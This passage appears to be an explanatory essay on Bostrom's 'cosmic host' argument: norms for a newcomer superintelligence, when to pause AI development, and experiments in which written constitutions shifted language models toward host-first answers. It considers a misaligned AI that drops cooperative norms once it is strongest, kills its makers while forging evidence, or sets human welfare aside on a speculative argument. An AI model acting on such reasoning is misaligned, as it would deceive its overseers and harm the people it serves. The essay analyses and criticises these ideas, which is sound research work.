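2. We might owe others some deference. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to get his way.
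3. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, the host probably knows them better than we do, since it surpasses us in almost every other field of knowledge.

Unlike the passenger, who has heard what the others want, we have heard nothing from any host. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than we are at working out the norms. In the meantime, he suggests imagining how our choices would look to observers with a different evolutionary history, and keeping resources available for moral purposes until we know more.

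In an earlier manuscript, Bostrom guesses that the norms for newcomers are to avoid harming anything the host is likely to care about, to cooperate, to contribute resources, and to be modest. The LessWrong critic has a similar list that includes keeping accurate beliefs, giving some moral weight to every being that can be harmed, preventing extreme suffering first, and avoiding irreversible steps. These guesses are sensible, but they resemble what many people who write about the subject already believe, and neither list is based on evidence about aliens.

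### A ladder of assumptions

The critic arranges the argument as a ladder, in which each assumption depends on those before it:

1. Rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. At least some advanced civilizations can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe as a whole.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
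5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% per step, it is about 3%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but someone who finds every step fairly plausible can still doubt the conclusion.

The critic is most doubtful about the first step. Octopuses and slime molds solve the problems of their own environments well without reasoning as humans do. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. In his view, dolphins have no radio telescopes partly because they don't need them, so this lack doesn't show that they are unintelligent.

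These examples are less of a problem for meetings in space, because any civilization that arrives at our border has built ships, so it must be able to plan and do engineering. But it needn't share our ideas about bargaining or morality, and Bostrom's norms depend on those as well. The critic also notes that it may be impossible to settle whether a host exists by reasoning alone, so even a superintelligence might have to search the sky for evidence.

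### What a welcome newcomer would be like

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to raising a child to be a good citizen. A good cosmic citizen would cooperate widely, respect the host's preferences, and help settle conflicts among the host's members when it could do so without making them worse. It could still use some of its resources for its own purposes.

The AI would also let others decide how much influence it should have. The host might give one vote to each person, each civilization or each joule of energy, or extra votes to older or more powerful civilizations. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't pick the system that seems fairest to us and insist on it whatever happens. Deferring to the host would prevent the war between two AIs that disagree about whose rule of fairness to use, provided that an established rule exists and the newcomer can find out what it is. Otherwise, any bully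 who claims to speak for the host could exploit the newcomer.

He extends this humility to how an AI makes decisions. The host may care how a newcomer reached a decision as well as what it decided, and he warns that "game theory may be morally suspect." If so, an AI that had spent a million years calculating which commitments would get it the best deal might make a poor impression, even if it ended up cooperating.

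The other important trait is having goals that modest resources can satisfy. Bostrom thinks most people would much rather be certain of getting one galaxy than have a 1% chance of getting a hundred. An AI with similar preferences would have less reason to gamble on war, and others could satisfy it without giving up much.

Bostrom thinks these traits probably matter more to the host than the AI's particular goals, but he rejects an argument that the goals don't matter at all. According to that argument, if civilizations like ours built all the members of the host, any AI we build would be one more draw from the same distribution of goals, which might seem fair to everyone. Bostrom disagrees partly because an AI's goals may refer to itself. If every existing AI wants a high reward for itself, another AI that wants a high reward for itself is no use to them. They would prefer one that wants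 them to have high rewards.

### Would a misaligned AI have these traits?

A misaligned superintelligence would understand the prudential reasons for following the host's norms as well as an aligned one would. If those reasons were strong enough, it would follow the norms out of self-interest. But it might stop once it learned that it was stronger than everyone within reach. Moral reasons would still apply, but only an AI that cared about morality would act on them.

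Whether the host would prefer an aligned AI depends on what usually happens when alignment fails. If failures produce AIs with competing goals that no amount of resources can satisfy, the host may want us to succeed. But if failures nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and most members of the host are themselves such AIs, the host may prefer that we fail.

A host-friendly AI may not be friendly to humans. Bostrom suggests it might be technically easier to build an AI with modest goals than one that fully shares human values. Such an AI could get along well with older civilizations and still have little interest in humans.

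### Would the host want us to hurry?

Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build a superintelligence, because humans have little knowledge of its norms, little motivation to follow them, and almost no power beyond one planet. A superintelligence could do far more for the host. One that was fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded the host would prefer it not to exist.

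A delay of a century hardly matters on an astronomical scale, but Bostrom is more concerned that a delay could become permanent. He thinks that the current yearly risk of human extinction is quite low but that the risk of permanent stagnation may not be. New weapons could make extinction more likely, and AI that detects and suppresses dissent could help a regime last forever.

He thinks some pauses are riskier than others, and compares two that each last six months. In the first, a developer with a lead of about a year stops to double-check its safety measures. That pause tends to stay short because competitors will eventually catch up. In the second, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban running any advanced models. This pause is more likely to continue, because public opposition may harden and the agencies enforcing the ban may gain power.

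Bostrom is much less sure how a delay would affect the AI's character. More time might help researchers solve alignment. But an earlier AI might improve more gradually, because it would have less spare computing power to use, and this could also help.

Suppose, for example, that without a pause, humanity is certain to build a superintelligence, which has a 60% chance of being cooperative. A long pause raises that chance to 80% but adds a 10% risk that nobody ever builds one. Let a cooperative AI be worth 1 to the host, no AI be worth 0, and an uncooperative AI be worth b. The host's expected value is then 0.6 + 0.4b without the pause and 0.72 + 0.18b with it. The pause is better for the host if b is less than about 0.55. This is the case if an uncooperative AI would harm the host, because b would then be negative.

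The host could want us to build superintelligence without wanting us to hurry. Bostrom accepts that it may want us to solve alignment first, if doing so doesn't significantly raise the risk of never building a superintelligence and the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host. He also says his paper doesn't try to cover everything that should influence the decision.

### Testing language models with a cosmic constitution

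The LessWrong critic also tested whether written instructions could make current AIs favor the host. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes the method and results. A constitution here is a document that sets out the principles a model should follow.

The tests began with a constitution of 37 clauses, modeled on one Anthropic had published. Six AI delegates proposed amendments to every clause. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy, and a representative of the cosmic host. Another model combined the amendments into two constitutions, one with a 10% credence that the host exists and one with a 90% credence.

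The experimenter then gave models 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous myths. For each dilemma, the model chose among three answers, which prioritized human welfare, reducing suffering, or the host's preferences. Most models answered each dilemma three times with each constitution and three times without one.

Without a constitution, Claude models tended to favor human welfare and GPT models reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time, more than the leading Claude and GPT models. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it to about 3%.

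The experimenter also wrote a version of the constitution that didn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare. In it, he or she instructed models to choose policies as an updateless agent would, and to keep commitments that they would want all similar agents to keep. The table shows how much each constitution increased the share of host-first answers.

| Model | 90% constitution | Version without cosmic content |
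|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |

This suggests that Gemini was responding to the reasoning about policies and not just to talk of aliens. But the second version also left out a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain part of the difference. In one dilemma, an engine causes intense suffering to trillions of simulated beings. Several models that favored the host without a constitution switched to preventing suffering when given the 90% constitution.

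Claude models were harder to influence. The 90% constitution increased host-first answers by 10 points for Sonnet 4.5, 4 for Opus 4.5 and 3 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 also chose human welfare 18 points less often, but mostly switched to reducing suffering. Three runs of 30 dilemmas give only 90 answers, so shifts of a few points could easily be due to chance.

A separate test used questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory, compared with 12 points for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have adopted some of the decision theory without becoming much more willing to put the host first.

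In a long debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy meant to be more sympathetic to Bostrom had largely given in by about turn 24. In another discussion, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10% constitution expressed a credence of 90%, even though the other models quoted the text to correct it. The experimenter couldn't reproduce the error later and suspects a problem with the model, which Google was retiring.

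AI models wrote most of the constitutions and all of the dilemmas, so the results may partly reflect how models respond to science fiction written by other models. A useful control would be a constitution of the same length and structure but with scrambled reasoning. If it changed Gemini's answers just as much, the change would have little to do with decision theory. The tests also only gave the constitutions as instructions to models that were already trained. Training a model on such a constitution might have a much larger effect.

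### Sparing one's makers as a signal

An older AI could judge a newcomer partly by how it had treated the people who built it. Another forum writer argues that this gives even a misaligned AI a reason to keep humans alive. The AI might meet an alien AI that is loyal to its own makers and disapproves of AIs that killed theirs. It can't bring humans back once it has destroyed them, but if it spares them, it can still decide later what to do. The reason for sparing them differs between decision theories.

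| Decision theory | Why an AI might spare its makers | When this reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | An older AI may find out how it treated them and respond | It expects no such meeting |
| Evidential | Sparing them is a good sign about its own future | It thinks ruthless AIs are more likely to survive |
| Functional or updateless | AIs that reason similarly will spare their makers too | It doesn't benefit from what those AIs do |

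The writer thinks the last reason is the strongest and the causal one the weakest. This ranking seems right for AIs that will never meet, but it undervalues the causal reason for an AI that expects contact. Such an AI doesn't need its choices to be correlated with anyone else's if others will be able to see what it did. The updateless reason also needs another step, because a misaligned AI may not care what happens to the makers of other AIs. It would care if sparing them were part of a wider policy of sparing the weak, which might one day benefit it too.

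One objection is that sparing humans proves nothing, because an untrustworthy AI could easily do it too. Suppose an older AI thinks half of all newcomers are trustworthy, that trustworthy ones always spare their makers, and that 90% of the others do so to appear trustworthy. If a newcomer spared its makers, the older AI's confidence that it is trustworthy rises only from 50% to about 53%, but if it killed them, that confidence falls to zero. A newcomer could therefore have a good reason to spare its makers even if doing so earned it almost no trust.

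This works only if the older AI can tell what happened. A newcomer might kill its makers and forge the evidence, or control their minds so that they seem content to visitors. The writer has no strong answer to this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, which would reduce their need for such evidence. The writer replies that an AI might not dare to open its mind to a stranger that could be far more capable. Its surviving makers would then be useful evidence, because it could show them without exposing its own code.

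An older AI might also care very little about a newcomer's makers. If it does care, the newcomer might do only the minimum the older AI requires, which could leave humans surviving for millions of years with no freedom and barely enough to live on. In his earlier manuscript, Bostrom suggests protecting humans more reliably by making an AI want to look after its makers as well as be a good cosmic citizen.

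### Serving human values first

AI developers usually start from human interests. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a forum essay, points out that an early constitution from Anthropic mainly covered human welfare and near-term harms, and essentially left out animals, other AIs and anything like a cosmic host.

Yudkowsky gives a more principled reason to put human values first. He thinks they are complex and easy to lose, and that a future shaped by other goals would probably contain almost nothing worthwhile. On this view, an AI that set human values aside to please other civilizations could lose nearly everything that matters, even if it satisfied them.

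Bostrom considers it a kind of selfishness to care only about life on Earth, and arrogant to insist that our norms prevail at any cost. But people still have to decide who interprets the host's wishes. One objection in the debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 was that appeals to a cosmic host avoid political questions about what humanity should do with superintelligence. A company or government could claim that the host favored its plans, and nobody could check whether this was true.

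If no host exists, an AI that follows Bostrom's view loses whatever it set aside for the host. Suppose it sets aside a tenth of its resources, and an offended host would take half of them. Deferring leaves the AI with 90% whether or not the host exists. Refusing leaves it with 100% if there is no such host and 50% if there is one. If the AI values resources linearly, it should therefore defer when the chance of such a host is above 20%. A five-step ladder meets this threshold if each step has an 80% chance, but falls far short if each has a 50% chance. If the AI could satisfy the host with 1% of its resources, the threshold would be only 2%.

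People whose needs a single galaxy could satisfy would lose little by giving up a tenth of a much larger territory. A mistake about what the host wants could harm them far more. An AI willing to shut itself down to please the host might do so because of a faulty argument, or it might refuse to protect humans because it had convinced itself that the host disapproved of them. If no host existed, the loss would benefit nobody.

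The LessWrong critic suggests giving cosmic norms only a small weight at first and increasing it as we gather evidence that they exist and learn what they require. This would limit the damage from an early mistake, but it might not satisfy a host that judges newcomers by their early behavior. Bostrom allows that the host might let us leave most decisions to wiser successors, as long as those successors would be willing to follow its norms. Developers could then put human welfare first for now and still avoid building an AI that wants unlimited resources or refuses to compromise.

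If humanity is among the first civilizations, its AI may have no agreement to join. The critic points out that the norms we gave the AI might then influence any later agreement, so we would have to decide for ourselves which norms should spread.
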